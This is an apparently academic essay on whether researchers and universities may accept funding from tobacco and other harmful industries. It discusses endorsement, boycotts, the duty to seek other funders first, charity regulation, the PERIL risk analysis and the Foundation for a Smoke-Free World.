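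A researcher might reply that any thanks are for the company's support of science, not for its cigarettes. Liberman (2019), in *But I Voted for Him for Other Reasons!*, examines this kind of excuse as voters, film fans and admirers of statues use it. To endorse something, in Liberman's sense, is to support it in a way that affirms that one values it. People can sometimes endorse a thing for its good features without also endorsing its bad ones. They must actually oppose the bad features, and the case must meet three further conditions:

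- Separability: what the good features mean to most people in the society does not include the bad ones.
- Proportionality: the bad features are not beyond the pale, and the good ones clearly outweigh them.
- Constrained choice: the person cannot get the same good elsewhere without too much trouble.

In Liberman's view, a statue of George Washington passes the first condition. Washington owned slaves, but his generalship and his willingness to give up power don't stand for slavery. A Confederate monument fails because the Southern states wanted states' rights so that they could keep slavery, and many Americans see that in the monument. An admirer may care only about states' rights, but nobody can change what a symbol means in public by privately meaning something else. History affects what a symbol means only if people know about it, though. Liberman thinks Volkswagen's link with Hitler is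 no longer part of what the company means, partly because few people have heard of it.

These conditions give plausible results for donors. Tobacco companies set up the Council for Tobacco Research to protect themselves. To anyone who knows that history, a cigarette company's support for lung science looks more like the Confederate monument than the Washington statue. A brewery's gift to a university orchestra would be much easier to separate from the harm that drinking causes.

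However, Liberman also holds that endorsement depends on a person's state of mind, so a researcher who despises the company but takes its money hasn't endorsed anything. The three conditions set out when people may endorse a donor, but not whether taking money is a way of endorsing one. Other people might still misunderstand. Liberman says that those who publicly endorse a flawed thing must do their best to prevent misunderstanding, and a grant-holder could do the same by saying openly what they think of the company.

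### A gift, a contract and a chair

How much acceptance expresses depends heavily on the form the money takes. Suppose the cigarette company offers a university $600,000, and only the form of the funding is undecided.

An anonymous gift brings the company no public thanks or honour, which Lessig saw as the advantage of secrecy, but the university usually still thanks the company privately. If even the university didn't know who sent the money, accepting it would express nothing about the company, and anyone who still objected would need another reason.

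A contract without the company's name on it expresses very little either, because people don't normally honour their customers. A plumber who mends a pipe at a cigarette factory isn't honouring the owners, and neither is a chemist who measures the nicotine in their products for a fee. Naming the company in a funding statement doesn't change this, since such a statement is closer to a warning than a tribute. But contract work is also the arrangement most like George's job, because the company sets the task. A chemist who has campaigned against smoking could therefore have a strong integrity objection to a contract even though it doesn't honour the company.

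A named chair is the opposite case. Its holder may do work that offends nobody, as in Adams and Gregan's example of an alcohol company funding a chair in emergency medicine. But the university has publicly attached the company's name to a professor, perhaps for decades, and Liberman thinks that more public and more permanent symbols generally signal stronger endorsement.

The university could remove most of that objection by accepting the money for an unnamed chair. If the company then withdrew the offer, the university would know that the company had been paying for the name. What acceptance expresses is therefore mainly a reason not to honour a donor. It is a reason to refuse the money only if the donor won't give it without the honour, or if the public would see accepting any gift from that donor as an honour.

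### The argument from boycotts

Shoppers who boycott a company face much the same doubts as researchers who refuse its grants, since one person's boycott rarely changes anything. *Commercial Boycotting and Conscientious Breach of Contract* (Mills and Saprai, 2018) defends boycotts by appealing to conscience. It concentrates on a hard case, in which a customer signs a contract and then discovers that the firm is, for example, exploiting its workers.

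Mills and Saprai reject the idea that people may boycott a firm only if the boycott is likely to work. Under that rule, whether a shopper may boycott would depend on what other shoppers do, and on facts about the firm that shoppers seldom know. The rule would also forbid boycotts that people think are justified but expect to fail. For example, the journalist Steve Bloomfield gave up supporting Aston Villa football club after 30 years because it had signed John Terry, a player known to have used racist language. Bloomfield didn't expect his decision to make any difference, but he felt he could no longer tell his son that Villa was his team.

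Mills and Saprai argue that complicity can't fully explain boycotts either, because people choose which wrongs to boycott. Some wrongs, such as modern slavery, give everyone a strong reason not to buy. Others give an extra reason to people with particular commitments. For example, a vegetarian who thinks it cruel to breed animals for food would be inconsistent to buy cosmetics tested on animals. Mills and Saprai think both kinds of reason can justify breaking a contract, provided the commitment is moral, sincerely held and reasonable, so a customer couldn't refuse to pay because a firm offends their taste in art.

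If conscience can justify breaking a contract, it can surely justify not signing one. But a researcher who hasn't signed anything hardly needs the argument, since nobody owes a company a grant application. The argument would be more useful to a researcher who learned halfway through a grant that the company was hiding evidence of harm.

The parallel is imperfect, however, because a boycott takes a little money from the firm, while a refused grant leaves it with more. Shoppers also mostly give up things they wanted for themselves, and Bloomfield gave up his own Saturdays, but a researcher who refuses a grant may be giving up something that patients wanted. Many people feel justified in boycotting, which is some evidence that they are, but it is weaker evidence about refusals that deprive other people.

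### May refuse or must refuse

People easily slide from the claim that a researcher may refuse tainted money to the different claim that a researcher must. Suppose a professor says, "I could never take tobacco money." Colleagues might admire this and soon adopt a rule that binds the whole department.

Integrity supports a permission to refuse the money much better than a rule that everyone must refuse it. When Williams calls the utilitarian answer wrong for George, he means at least that George doesn't have to take the job. It is less clear whether George would act wrongly if his children's troubles wore him down and he took it. Even if he would, the reason would come from his own commitments. The keen rival has no objection to chemical weapons, so integrity gives the rival no reason to turn the job down. If the rival ought to refuse, it must be because of what chemical weapons do to people.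 Similarly, a doctor who has fought cigarette companies for thirty years can't condemn a younger colleague for taking their money just because the doctor couldn't have taken it.

A person can also have good reason to refuse without having a duty to. Liberman used to show ethics students a clip in which the comedian Louis C.K. calls his own life evil because he could sell his expensive car and feed starving children. After C.K. admitted to sexual misconduct, showing the clip still seemed permissible to Liberman, who knew of no other comedian who had made the point so well. Liberman nevertheless decided to stop using it for the time being.

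A duty to refuse needs a reason that applies whatever the researcher cares about. The wrong might be so grave that it gives everyone a strong reason to stay away, as Mills and Saprai think modern slavery does. Or taking the money might involve honouring the company in a way that nobody should. If a company's good works can't be separated from its bad ones, Liberman's first condition rules out a public tribute to it by anyone, including people who have never thought about tobacco.

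Jim's case suggests that even the permission to refuse has limits. Suppose a study has a 2% chance of leading to a treatment that would save 1,000 people, and nobody but the cigarette company will ever pay for it. On average the study would save 20 lives, one more than Jim saves by shooting. Taking a cheque is also far less terrible than killing a man, so if Jim should shoot, it is hard to see how the researcher could be free to refuse. One possible answer is that Jim's prisoners are standing in front of him and will certainly die, while the patients are unknown and the treatment may never exist. Williams thought the presence of the victims might matter, but didn't say how much. Most real refusals are easier to defend, because the study is less likely to save lives and another funder may turn up.

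### Institutions that spend for others

George is deciding about his own life, but a university that turns down $600,000 decides for its researchers, its students and perhaps some patients. Williams deliberately left cases of acting for others out of his discussion of self-indulgence. Politicians, for example, act for people who expect results from them and may trust them, so it is an open question whether and how far a politician's private moral judgement should count.

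Pension trustees are in a similar position. Ennis and Parkhill thought the real issues for trustees who held South African investments were what selling would do to the fund and whether they would be doing their duty. A trustee who found the shares revolting could sell any they owned personally or resign, but the pensions belonged to other people.

Prospect mentions the opposite view, that charities have nothing if they don't stand by their morals. This is plausible for a charity with a definite cause. People give to a cancer charity because they want fewer people to get cancer, so trustees who refuse tobacco money are acting on a commitment that most donors probably share. A large university seldom has such a shared commitment. Its professors disagree about oil and gambling, so if the head of the university refuses money on grounds of conscience, it is unclear whose conscience the refusal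 reflects. The university may protect integrity better by letting people opt out of working on projects or holding chairs paid for by companies they object to.

What acceptance expresses may matter more for institutions than for individuals. Liberman notes that a government-approved Confederate monument signals that the state doesn't respect all its citizens equally, which a Confederate flag on private property does not. A university's honours carry a similar authority. Guests who hear a lung researcher thank a cigarette company in a dinner speech will take it as one person's opinion, but if the university puts the company's name over the door of its medical school, patients can reasonably take that as the university's own opinion of the company.

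## Must researchers try every other funder first?

Refusing a cigarette company's grant is easier to defend if somebody else may pay for the study, and accepting it is easier to defend if nobody will. So it matters how hard the researcher has looked. The exhaustion test has three main versions:

- The strict version allows a researcher to take the money only if every other funder has refused.
- The reasonable version allows it once a fair search has failed.
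- The graded version has no pass mark. The easier other money is to get, the harder it is to justify taking this money.

Suppose twelve charities and public agencies sometimes fund lung research. The lung researcher has applied to the four most likely to say yes, and all four have refused. The cigarette company then offers $600,000. Under the strict version, the researcher must still apply to the other eight. Under the reasonable version, they can probably accept, as long as they chose the four sensibly and wrote decent applications. Under the graded version, the four refusals make the company's money easier to justify, but the researcher still has to ask whether the study is good enough and the harm small enough.

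The European science academies (ALLEA) write in their statement that "the easier it is to access other funds (without conflicts of interest)", "the more questionable" riskier commercial funding becomes. Money from a company that sells nicotine patches would not count as such an alternative for research on smoking, because the company also has a stake in that research. ALLEA does not say here that researchers must apply to other funders. It mentions a search only later, as an option for an institution that has decided a collaboration has too many ethical problems.

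Almost no researcher could meet the strict version of this requirement if they took it literally. Foundations open new programmes, application deadlines recur every year, and a researcher who had tried every funder in Britain would still have to try those in other countries, such as Japan.

### Scarcity as a defence

Tobacco researchers have argued about this for more than twenty years. In February 2003, about 75 people from universities, government agencies, charities and the tobacco industry met in New Orleans to discuss industry funding. They did not agree on whether scientists could take it. The American Legacy Foundation's *Summary Tobacco Funding & Scientific Research Workshop* (2003) notes that many scientists lacked money, especially for work on products possibly less dangerous than cigarettes, and that industry money could help younger scientists in particular. Joanna Cohen, a tobacco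 researcher at the University of Toronto, wrote the meeting's background paper, the American Legacy Foundation's *Accepting Tobacco Industry Funding for Research* (2003). It reports a stronger argument, that nobody else could or would pay for the kind of research tobacco companies are willing to support.

There was some evidence of a shortage. Cohen, Zeller and colleagues point out in *Criteria for evaluating tobacco control research funding programs* that tobacco caused almost 30% of American cancer deaths, while tobacco research received only 2.3% of the National Cancer Institute's budget in 2003. But these figures don't show how many good projects went without money. Scientists already knew what was causing those deaths, so a dollar spent on tobacco research might have achieved less than one spent on a cancer that nobody understood.

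One of the paper's co-authors, Thomas Eissenberg, had proposed in 2006 that tobacco companies should pay independent researchers to test new products that the companies hoped would be less harmful. The blog post *Tobacco Control Researcher Proposes Tobacco Industry Funding of "Independent" Tobacco Control Research* (2006) said this was the first such proposal from within tobacco control that the blogger knew of. As Cohen and colleagues summarise Eissenberg's argument, the companies should pay to have their own products evaluated, and a charity or government that paid instead would be subsidising them. Someone who justifies taking industry money by the scarcity of other funding has a reason to try a charity first. Eissenberg's argument doesn't depend on scarcity, so someone who accepts it has no such reason, even if the charity would say yes.

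More recently, Hughes and colleagues defended taking tobacco money in a letter to the journal *Addiction*. According to a reply in the same journal, *Why some researchers choose not to work with the tobacco industry* (2019), they stressed the need to use every available resource against smoking, including the industry's. Chapman (2018) disagrees with this reasoning in *Is Big Tobacco really trying to get out of tobacco*. He writes that research on illegal drugs is important too, but nobody would seriously suggest that drug dealers should fund it. The comparison is a little unfair, since cigarettes are legal, but it does show that a shortage of money can't make every source acceptable.

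Industry money is also more dangerous when other funding is scarce. A company may keep paying only if it likes the questions or the results, and Cohen and colleagues say this apparent dependence becomes more acute when research money is scarce. A chapter published by the World Health Organization (WHO, 2017) attributes repeated conflicts of interest in tobacco research to the shortage of public and non-profit money, and adds that companies often expect a say in how researchers design, conduct and report their studies. A researcher who has passed the strict exhaustion test has no other funders, and so may find it much harder to refuse to let the company edit a paper than a researcher who has three.

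### Charity trustees start from yes

The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, starts from the opposite presumption. Its announcement *New guidance for charities facing decisions about donations* (2024) tells trustees to start from a position of accepting donations. Its blog post *The UK's charitable spirit must be nurtured* (2024) explains that the law generally expects charities to accept donations unless they have a very good reason to refuse. (They must always refuse the proceeds of crime.) The Fundraising Regulator's *Responsibilities of those who govern charitable institutions* goes further and says that charities must not refuse or return donations except in exceptional circumstances, and must document any decision to do so.

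So a trustee who refuses money has to write down why, while the exhaustion test requires a researcher who accepts it to explain where else they looked. The rules differ partly because trustees look after other people's interests, and the Charity Commission warns them not to let their personal views lead them to act against the charity's interests. They also differ because most charities don't produce evidence about their donors' products that the money could bias. A food bank funded by a brewery, for example, doesn't study liver disease.

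The guidance still gives trustees wide discretion to refuse a donation. Civil Society (2024) quotes a passage that lets them consider how far a donation conflicts with the charity's purposes and what its other donors think. A lung charity could probably turn down a cigarette company on these grounds without looking for other money first, but a charity for the homeless would find it harder to explain the same decision.

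The availability of other money also matters under this guidance, because trustees have to consider the risks of refusing a gift, including lost income and reduced services. Refusing does much more harm if the charity would have to close a hostel than if it could replace the money within a month. This is close to ALLEA's graded version, except that the trustees begin by assuming they will accept. The strict version fits badly with the guidance because it would make refusal the default until the search for other funders was over. Most English universities are legally charities, so the people who run them could find it hard to follow both a strict rule on donations and this guidance.

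### War, self-defence and stem cells

Several other rules permit an act only when nothing else will do. In just war theory, the branch of ethics about when and how states may fight, war must be a last resort. The political philosopher Michael Walzer points out that, taken literally, this would rule out all wars, since diplomats can always hold one more meeting. Theorists therefore usually take the rule to require that reasonable alternatives have failed or clearly would fail.

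Self-defence has a similar requirement of necessity. On the usual moral view, someone who can stop an attacker by locking a door may not shoot him instead.

Some laws on embryo research also require scientists to consider other methods. Germany bans the destruction of embryos for research, but its Stem Cell Act of 2002 allows work on some imported embryonic stem cells. Scientists must first answer as much of their question as they can with animal cells or animal experiments, and must have reason to think that they can't answer the rest with other kinds of cell. British law allows research on embryos themselves, but the regulator may license a project only if it is satisfied that the project needs embryos.

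| Rule | What has to fail first | What the rule assumes about the act |
|---|---|---|
| Last resort in war | Reasonable peaceful means | War kills innocent people but may prevent something worse |
| Necessity in self-defence | Less harmful ways to stop the attack | Even an attacker's injuries count for something, but less than the victim's |
| German stem cell law | Animal research and other cells | Using embryonic cells has a moral cost that important research can justify |
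| Exhaustion test | Other funders | Taking the money has a moral cost that useful research can justify |

Each rule makes sense only if the act is bad enough to need a special reason but not so bad that no reason could justify it. A harmless act requires no search for alternatives, and a surgeon who has asked every possible donor for a kidney still may not take one from an unwilling patient. People who think an embryo has the same rights as a child find the German rule far too weak, while those who think an embryo is only a cluster of cells find the rule a waste of time. Industry money divides people in the same way. Chapman would probably reject tobacco money however long the researcher had searched for other funders, while Tofel would let a newsroom take OpenAI's money without searching.

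Necessity is also never enough by itself to justify an act. A farmer may not shoot a boy who is stealing apples, even if there is no other way to save the apples. Similarly, being rejected by twelve other funders doesn't make a company's grant acceptable if the study is trivial and the company will use the results to fight a health warning. Cohen's background paper notes that many critics don't consider a need for funds a sufficient reason to take money from an industry with tobacco's record.

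The comparison with war can make the exhaustion test look more demanding than it should be. A government should try very hard to find alternatives to a war that would kill thousands of people. Taking $50,000 from a brewery to study sleep does much less harm, if it does any, so a much shorter search for other funders should be enough.

### Reasons to search

The most direct argument for trying other funders first is that the search can show whether the harm is avoidable. If a charity would have paid for the scarring study, the researcher helped the cigarette company's reputation needlessly. If the search fails, the researcher can better answer critics by saying that the study would not have happened without the company.

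Searching for other funders also guards against wishful thinking. In the example used for the accept-or-refuse formula, the researcher should refuse if the chance of other funding is above 65%. If the true chance is 80%, accepting does more harm than good, but a researcher who badly wants the grant may persuade themselves that the chance is 50% and conclude from the formula that they should accept. They needn't be dishonest to make this mistake, since most people find it easy to believe that nobody else would fund their work. Applying to a few other funders replaces the guess with evidence, although a researcher who prefers the company's money could deliberately submit weak applications.

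Another reason to try the industry last is that taking its money can rule out other funding. According to Cohen's background paper, by 2003 the National Cancer Institute of Canada and the National Heart Foundation of Australia would not fund researchers who had tobacco support. Cancer Research UK refused researchers whose faculty or school had it. Cancer councils in Australia had the strictest rule, refusing anyone at an institution where any colleague took tobacco money. A researcher who tried a charity first could still go to a tobacco company afterwards, but one who took the company's money first might no longer be eligible for the charity's.

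The exhaustion test leaves out the effect of a grant on the researcher's colleagues. Suppose a researcher in a department of 20 tries every other funder, fails, and accepts a tobacco grant. The researcher has passed even the strict version of the test, but under the Australian rule the other 19 can no longer apply to the cancer councils. If two of them would have won grants, the department has lost two projects to gain one. A fair test would therefore cover colleagues' funding as well as the researcher's own.

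The argument that searching for other funders keeps funding diverse is weaker. Suppose ten researchers would all take a company's money because it is the easiest to get, but six of them find other funders when they look. Those six can criticise the company without risking their grants, and only four projects stop if it pulls out. This is a real benefit if the six found money that would otherwise have gone unspent or gone to something worse.

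The commentary *Warning*, whose author had taken unrestricted tobacco grants, objects that money from anti-tobacco organisations also comes with conditions, and often with a strong hint about what the research should conclude. It describes industry grants as the only serious threat to these funders' control of the field. The author had an obvious interest in making this objection, but a strict requirement to try every other funder first would give such funders first choice of every project. A researcher whose method they all disliked would have to turn to the industry or abandon the project.

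### Why did the others say no?

A failed search for funding can mean that money is short or that the project is weak. Suppose 100 good projects and 100 weak ones apply to a charity. If the charity has plenty of money, it might fund 80 of the good projects and 20 of the weak ones. Weak projects then make up 80 of the 100 it refuses, or 80% of those that could pass the exhaustion test. If money is scarce, the charity might fund only 30 good projects and 10 weak ones. Weak projects then make up 90 of the 160 it refuses, or 56%. A refusal is therefore stronger evidence that a project is weak when money is plentiful, which is a reason for a university to look harder at industry-funded projects in well-funded fields.

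A well-known dispute about passive smoking shows how hard it can be to tell the two apart. In 2003 the British Medical Journal published a study by the epidemiologists James Enstrom and Geoffrey Kabat, who found no significant link between other people's smoke and deaths from tobacco-related disease in California. A state programme funded by a cigarette surtax paid for the early work but refused to continue. The Center for Indoor Air Research, which got most of its money from tobacco companies, paid for the rest. According to the paper's disclosure, Enstrom took industry money because it was "impossible for him to obtain equivalent funds from other sources".

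The surtax programme's reviewers had judged the renewal application scientifically inadequate, but the programme had also lost 85% of its budget that year. An outsider can't easily tell which mattered more. Enstrom had also approached the Council for Tobacco Research as early as 1975, apparently without success, so he didn't turn to the industry only at the end. That doesn't make the disclosure false, since it described recent years. In *Defending legitimate epidemiologic research*, Enstrom (2007) insists that the companies had no influence on the study and accuses critics of distorting his contacts with them.

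If the disclosure is true, it answers the charge that Enstrom could have used cleaner money, but it isn't evidence that the study was right or wrong. Holman and Bruner's model of industrial selection suggests another worry. If independent funders reject a method and a company that likes its results funds it instead, the researcher has honestly passed the exhaustion test, but the company has still kept in use a method that suits it.

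### If it's wrong, why would a search excuse it?

A sceptic can object to all three versions of the test with a dilemma:

1. Taking the company's money is either acceptable or wrong.
2. If it is acceptable, the researcher may take it without searching.
3. If it is wrong, a failed search doesn't make it right.
4. So the search makes no difference.

Taking the money when there are alternatives is a different act from taking it when there are none. A passer-by may break a window to rescue a child from a burning house if the front door is locked, but not if it is open. The damage to the owner's property is a reason against breaking the window in both cases, but the child's life outweighs it only when breaking the window is necessary.

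Whether a study justifies the harm of taking a company's money can likewise depend on whether someone else would fund it. Suppose again that the scarring study is worth 100 and that taking the company's money does 35 in harm. If nobody else will pay, the study happens only if the researcher accepts, and its value outweighs the harm. If a charity would pay for the same study, accepting only saves the researcher the trouble of an application, which is hardly worth 35. Liberman's condition about constrained choice has the same structure.

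The sceptic might then reply that what matters is whether another funder exists, not whether the researcher has looked for one. This is partly right. If a researcher accepts the company's money without looking, and it later turns out that nobody else would have paid, the result is the same as if they had searched. But the researcher took an unnecessary risk with other people's interests. We can criticise them for that, just as we can criticise someone who smashes a window without trying the door, even if the door turns out to have been locked.

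The dilemma is still a good objection to some uses of the test. If a company makes its money from forced labour, its victims might reasonably say that no number of rejection letters from other funders would justify working with it. A doctor who has fought cigarette companies for thirty years might feel the same about a tobacco grant, because being turned down by twelve charities wouldn't change what taking the money would mean to the doctor. If a grant does no harm at all, researchers don't need a search for other funders to excuse taking it. The exhaustion test is useful only between these extremes, which is probably where most disputed grants are.

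### Two projects and one independent grant

A researcher who finds independent money often takes it from another researcher, which the example has so far left out. Suppose two projects are competing for a charity's only grant, and the loser can go ahead only with the cigarette company's money. One is the scarring study, and the other tests whether the company's new heated tobacco product is safer than cigarettes.

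Each project is worth 100. Funding either one improves the company's reputation, which does 25 in harm. Loss of independence lowers the value of the scarring study by only 10, because the company has no particular interest in how lungs scar. It lowers the value of the product study by 50, because the company badly wants a specific answer and readers will distrust the result even if it is correct.

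| Who gets the charity's grant | Value of the scarring study | Value of the product study | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarring study | 100 | 100 − 25 − 50 = 25 | 125 |
| Product study | 100 − 25 − 10 = 65 | 100 | 165 |

If the scarring researcher applies to the charity first and wins the grant, they avoid 35 in harm but cause 75 in harm to the other project, so the total is 40 lower than if they had gone straight to the company. If both projects had been scarring studies, the total would have been 165 either way, and applying to the charity first would only have changed which researcher had to take the tobacco money.

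So when the amount of independent money is fixed and both projects will go ahead, the overall result is better if that money goes to the project that has to judge the industry. Requiring everybody to try the charity first doesn't achieve this, because the money then goes to whoever applies first or writes the best application. It would be better if researchers whose work the company has no stake in didn't apply to the charity, or if the charity gave priority to projects that test the industry's products. The charity is better placed to direct the money, since it sees all the applications and the researchers don't.

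The conclusion depends on the figures. Companies may gain more from funding an admirable project than a controversial one. If the company's reputational gain from the scarring study caused harm of 65 instead of 25, the two totals would be equal, and above 65 the charity should fund the scarring study. The product researcher might also refuse tobacco money on principle. The total would then be only 100 if the charity funded the scarring study, so the case for funding the product study would be even stronger.

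The supply of independent money may not be fixed either. A charity that turns away dozens of excellent applications can use them to ask its donors for more, and an agency can do the same with the government. If researchers went straight to the industry, these funders would have no such applications to show. I know of no good evidence on how large this effect is, but it gives the researcher who studies scarring some reason to apply to independent funders even if they expect to be rejected.

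Eissenberg wants tobacco companies to pay for the product tests that most need independence, which is consistent with this conclusion as long as the companies don't choose who does the work. Cohen and colleagues think industry money for product tests would be more acceptable if it came through an independent body or a legal requirement than if it went directly to universities. Chapman also mentions proposals for a compulsory tax on the industry to pay for outside research. With such a tax, the product researcher would not need the charity's grant, so the scarring researcher could have it.

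### When to stop looking

Every application takes time, and a study that starts late helps fewer people. Suppose each application costs the scarring study 5, for the work of writing it and a six-month wait, and that a successful one avoids the 35 in harm from taking the company's money. Another application is worth making if its chance of success is above 5 ÷ 35, or about 14%. (This assumes that the charity's money would not have gone to another project as good.)

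If the four likeliest funders each have a 25% chance of saying yes, the researcher should try all four. If the other eight each have a 5% chance, the researcher should stop after the first four. Trying all eight, one at a time, would find money about a third of the time, avoiding about 12 in harm on average. But it would take nearly seven more applications on average, which would do about 34 in harm and delay the study by more than three years. With these figures, the strict version of the test does almost three times as much harm as it prevents.

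Much of that burden comes from applying to one funder at a time. Suppose that writing an application counts as 1 unit of burden and a six-month wait as 4. Applying to all eight funders at once then adds up to 12 units, 8 for the applications and 4 for the single wait, which is about what the researcher can expect to gain. So researchers should usually apply to several funders at once. They can talk to the company in the meantime, as long as they don't take its money before hearing from funders who would disqualify them for it.

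Delay matters more in some fields than in others. If the study concerned a fast-moving epidemic and a six-month wait meant a loss of 20, an application would need a 60% chance of success to be worth making. Delay also matters more to some people. A professor with a permanent job can wait a year for an answer, but a young scientist whose contract ends in June may have to leave research. Universities therefore have a reason to give junior researchers money to live on while they search, so that the exhaustion test doesn't fall hardest on them.

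### Who has to prove it?

Researchers can't prove that nobody else would have funded their study, so requiring such proof would in practice ban industry money. But it would also be unreasonable to make critics prove that another funder would have said yes, since they don't know where the researcher applied or what was in the application.

A fairer arrangement would divide the work between the researcher and anyone who thinks the search was too narrow. The researcher can quickly give the university a list of where they applied, when, how much they asked for and what answer they got. A critic can then name a funder that the researcher missed, and the researcher can either explain why they didn't try it or go back and apply. Enstrom's disclosure was unusually detailed for its time, but it did not include such a list, so readers had no way to check whether "impossible" was accurate.

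The list should also include partial offers. Enstrom wrote of "equivalent" funds, which leaves open how much less money a researcher should accept to avoid the industry. A researcher offered $500,000 by a charity for a $600,000 study could probably recruit fewer patients and go ahead, but $50,000 might not pay for any study worth doing. Listing the offers lets someone other than the applicant judge whether the smaller study would have been good enough.

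How much proof researchers should give that they tried other funders depends on what is at stake. For a small grant on a subject the company has no interest in, a sentence about where else the researcher applied is enough. For a test of the company's own product, a university might reasonably want to see the rejection letters and ask its research office whether it knows of any other funders. A researcher who needs something only the company has, such as its unpublished data, can truthfully say there was no alternative, but the lack of an alternative also allows the company to ask for so much in return.

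## What conditions and policies do institutions apply to such money?

A researcher who has found no other funder still has to agree terms with the company, and the university has to decide whether to allow the grant. It could accept whatever the company offers or ban the industry's money. Institutions have also developed options between those extremes: rating the risk of each offer, attaching conditions, sending the money through an independent body, or making researchers ask permission before they apply.

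### Scoring a grant with PERIL

Adams (2007), in *Assessing whether to receive funding support from tobacco, alcohol, gambling*, argued that treating industry money as a matter of all or nothing discourages people from discussing it. He preferred a continuum, running from minor involvements to conflicts of interest that nobody could manage. To place an offer on it he devised the PERIL analysis, whose letters stand for five factors:

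- Purpose: how far the aims of the funder and the recipient diverge.
- Extent: how much the recipient relies on the money.
- Relevant harm: how much harm the product does. Adams thinks lottery tickets do less than electronic gambling machines, for example.
- Identifiers: how visibly the recipient is associated with the funder, for instance through a logo on its reports.
- Link: how directly the money passes from one to the other.

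The research group, ideally with its managers and board members, discusses each factor and tries to agree on a rating of low, medium, high or very high. Adams and Gregan give no formula for combining the ratings. The group discusses the overall risk and then decides.

Suppose the lung researcher's institute applies PERIL to the cigarette company's $600,000. The company will pay $200,000 a year for three years, which is 2% of the institute's annual income of $10 million but 20% of the $1 million that the researcher's laboratory spends each year. The company also plans to announce the grant. The last column shows how the ratings might change if the company gave the money to an independent research council, which then chose the laboratory.

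| Factor | Facts | Paid directly | Paid through a council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The institute wants fewer people to have lung disease, and the company sells cigarettes | Very high | Very high |
| Extent | 2% of the institute's income, 20% of the laboratory's | High | Medium |
| Relevant harm | Cigarettes kill many of their users | Very high | Very high |
| Identifiers | The company announces the grant, and papers name it as the funder | High | Medium |
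| Link | Direct or through the council | Very high | Low |

The council lowers three of the ratings but can't change the other two, which depend on what the company sells and on the institute's purpose. A tobacco grant to a health researcher therefore has two very high ratings that no contract can lower.

People can also disagree about the ratings. Babor and McGovern (2007) applied PERIL to a real offer from Philip Morris, which had invited scientists to apply to its external research programme. They thought the money was unlikely to compromise a medical school with many government grants, though individual investigators might come to depend on it. They rated the link as indirect, perhaps because of the distinguished board of outside scientists mentioned in *Funding opportunity from a tobacco company*, the University of Hong Kong's version of the case. But Cohen and colleagues use the same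 programme as an example of direct funding, because the company paid universities itself.

A bigger limitation is that none of PERIL's five factors concerns how much good the study would do or whether anyone else would pay for it. A group that used only PERIL would give a trivial study the same ratings as one that produced a cure, though PERIL could still help someone estimate the harm in the accept-or-refuse formula.

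Replying to Babor and McGovern and other commentators, Adams wrote that researchers were "arguably a special case", because they produce the knowledge that guides society's response to the harm. He recommended that research institutions refuse all direct funding from tobacco, alcohol and gambling companies by default and make exceptions only through a documented procedure, so for researchers his continuum comes quite close to a ban.

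### Four ways to pay for tobacco research

PERIL rates a single offer. In 2009 Cohen and colleagues looked at whole funding programmes and asked whether any arrangement for using tobacco money could satisfy researchers who work against smoking. Their paper followed a workshop of 30 people, some of whom took the industry's money themselves while others thought that nobody in the field should. The paper proposes eight criteria:

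1. The process for choosing projects is transparent and independent of the industry.
2. Researchers compete for the money, and qualified reviewers judge their applications.
3. Researchers own their data and are free to publish.
4. Nobody with a stake in the results sets the research agenda.
5. An independent board runs the programme without needing the sponsor's approval.
6. Written rules guard against conflicts of interest among applicants and reviewers.
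7. The industry gains as little as possible in public relations that would harm public health.
8. The programme has a realistic chance of coming into existence.

Cohen and colleagues then applied these criteria to four models.

| Model | Independence of the research | Public relations gain | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tobacco tax or licence fee, set by law | Potentially very high | Almost none | Low in most places, though California has done it |
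| Payments ordered by a court | Potentially very high | None if the company loses, slightly more if it settles | Low, since most countries lack the legal system for it |
| Voluntary payments through an independent body | Good if the body really is independent | Some | Low to moderate |
| Voluntary payments straight to universities | Poor, because companies control the topics | Extremely high | High, and already the most common |

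The most acceptable funding models were the hardest to set up, and the least acceptable was the easiest. This isn't surprising, since a company is more willing to pay for research when it gets something in return.

The tax may be less secure than Cohen and colleagues expected. They thought it would provide fairly permanent and predictable funding, but California's surtax programme had already lost most of its budget once, in the year it turned Enstrom down. They also warn that legislators might give the industry a seat on the committee that awards the money. Adams, who is more sceptical, says in Freudenberg's interview with him, *Moral Jeopardy*, that most leading gambling researchers have taken industry money directly or indirectly, including through levies on gambling. He would rather governments paid for the research out of general revenue. Researchers' budgets would then no longer depend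 on the industry's sales, but this would abandon the principle that those who cause the harm should pay for studying it.

Cohen and colleagues' example of the third model is the Health Effects Institute, which receives money from car makers and the US Environmental Protection Agency. Sponsors and others can comment on a draft research plan, but the institute's own research committee decides its contents. Sponsors usually commit for five years at a time. One of the paper's seven authors worked at the institute, so the paper's favourable account of it isn't entirely independent. Cohen and colleagues knew of no tobacco company that had ever given research money to a truly independent body.

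### The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World

In September 2017, Philip Morris International promised $80 million a year for 12 years to a new charity, the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World. The company was not bound by the American settlement and court order that had closed the Council for Tobacco Research and stopped companies from recreating it. Tobacco Asia's *PMI Supports, WHO Opposes Smoke-Free Initiative* reported that the Foundation would have an independent research agenda, own its data, be free to publish and have strict protections against conflicts of interest. These promises match several of the 2009 criteria almost word for word.

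The written terms were weaker. Legg, Clift and Gilmore (2023), in *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's scientific outputs*, point out that the 2018 agreement tied the money to research on "tobacco harm reduction". This usually means moving smokers to less harmful nicotine products, which Philip Morris International also sells. The agreement did not cover research on broader measures against tobacco. A 2020 revision changed the promise that the Foundation would be "free from influence" to "free from improper influence".

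The company could also pay less than it had first promised. According to *Foundation for a Smoke-Free World*, a TobaccoTactics page written by critics of the industry, the company gave $45 million in 2020 and $17.5 million in 2022. A foundation with one donor has reason to worry about next year's payment, even if nobody mentions it.

Legg and colleagues collected more than 700 documents over four years and compared the Foundation's conduct with a list of tactics that industries have used to influence science. Some of the conduct they found is hard to excuse. On a publishing platform where authors suggest their own reviewers, the Foundation invited one of its grantees to review a paper, and the grantee praised it without declaring the connection. A journal published nine articles on the international tobacco control treaty, all by the Foundation's staff or grantees, and did not disclose that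 both editors involved had financial links to the Foundation. One grantee told a New Zealand parliamentary committee that studies had not proven that cigarette smoke in cars causes disease.

Other parts of the analysis are weaker. Two of the three researchers had drawn up the list of tactics themselves, and they did not check how often other foundations would match it. A vaccine charity, for example, would also fund research that presents vaccines as a solution. Research on switching smokers to other products may be correct and useful even though it suits the company.

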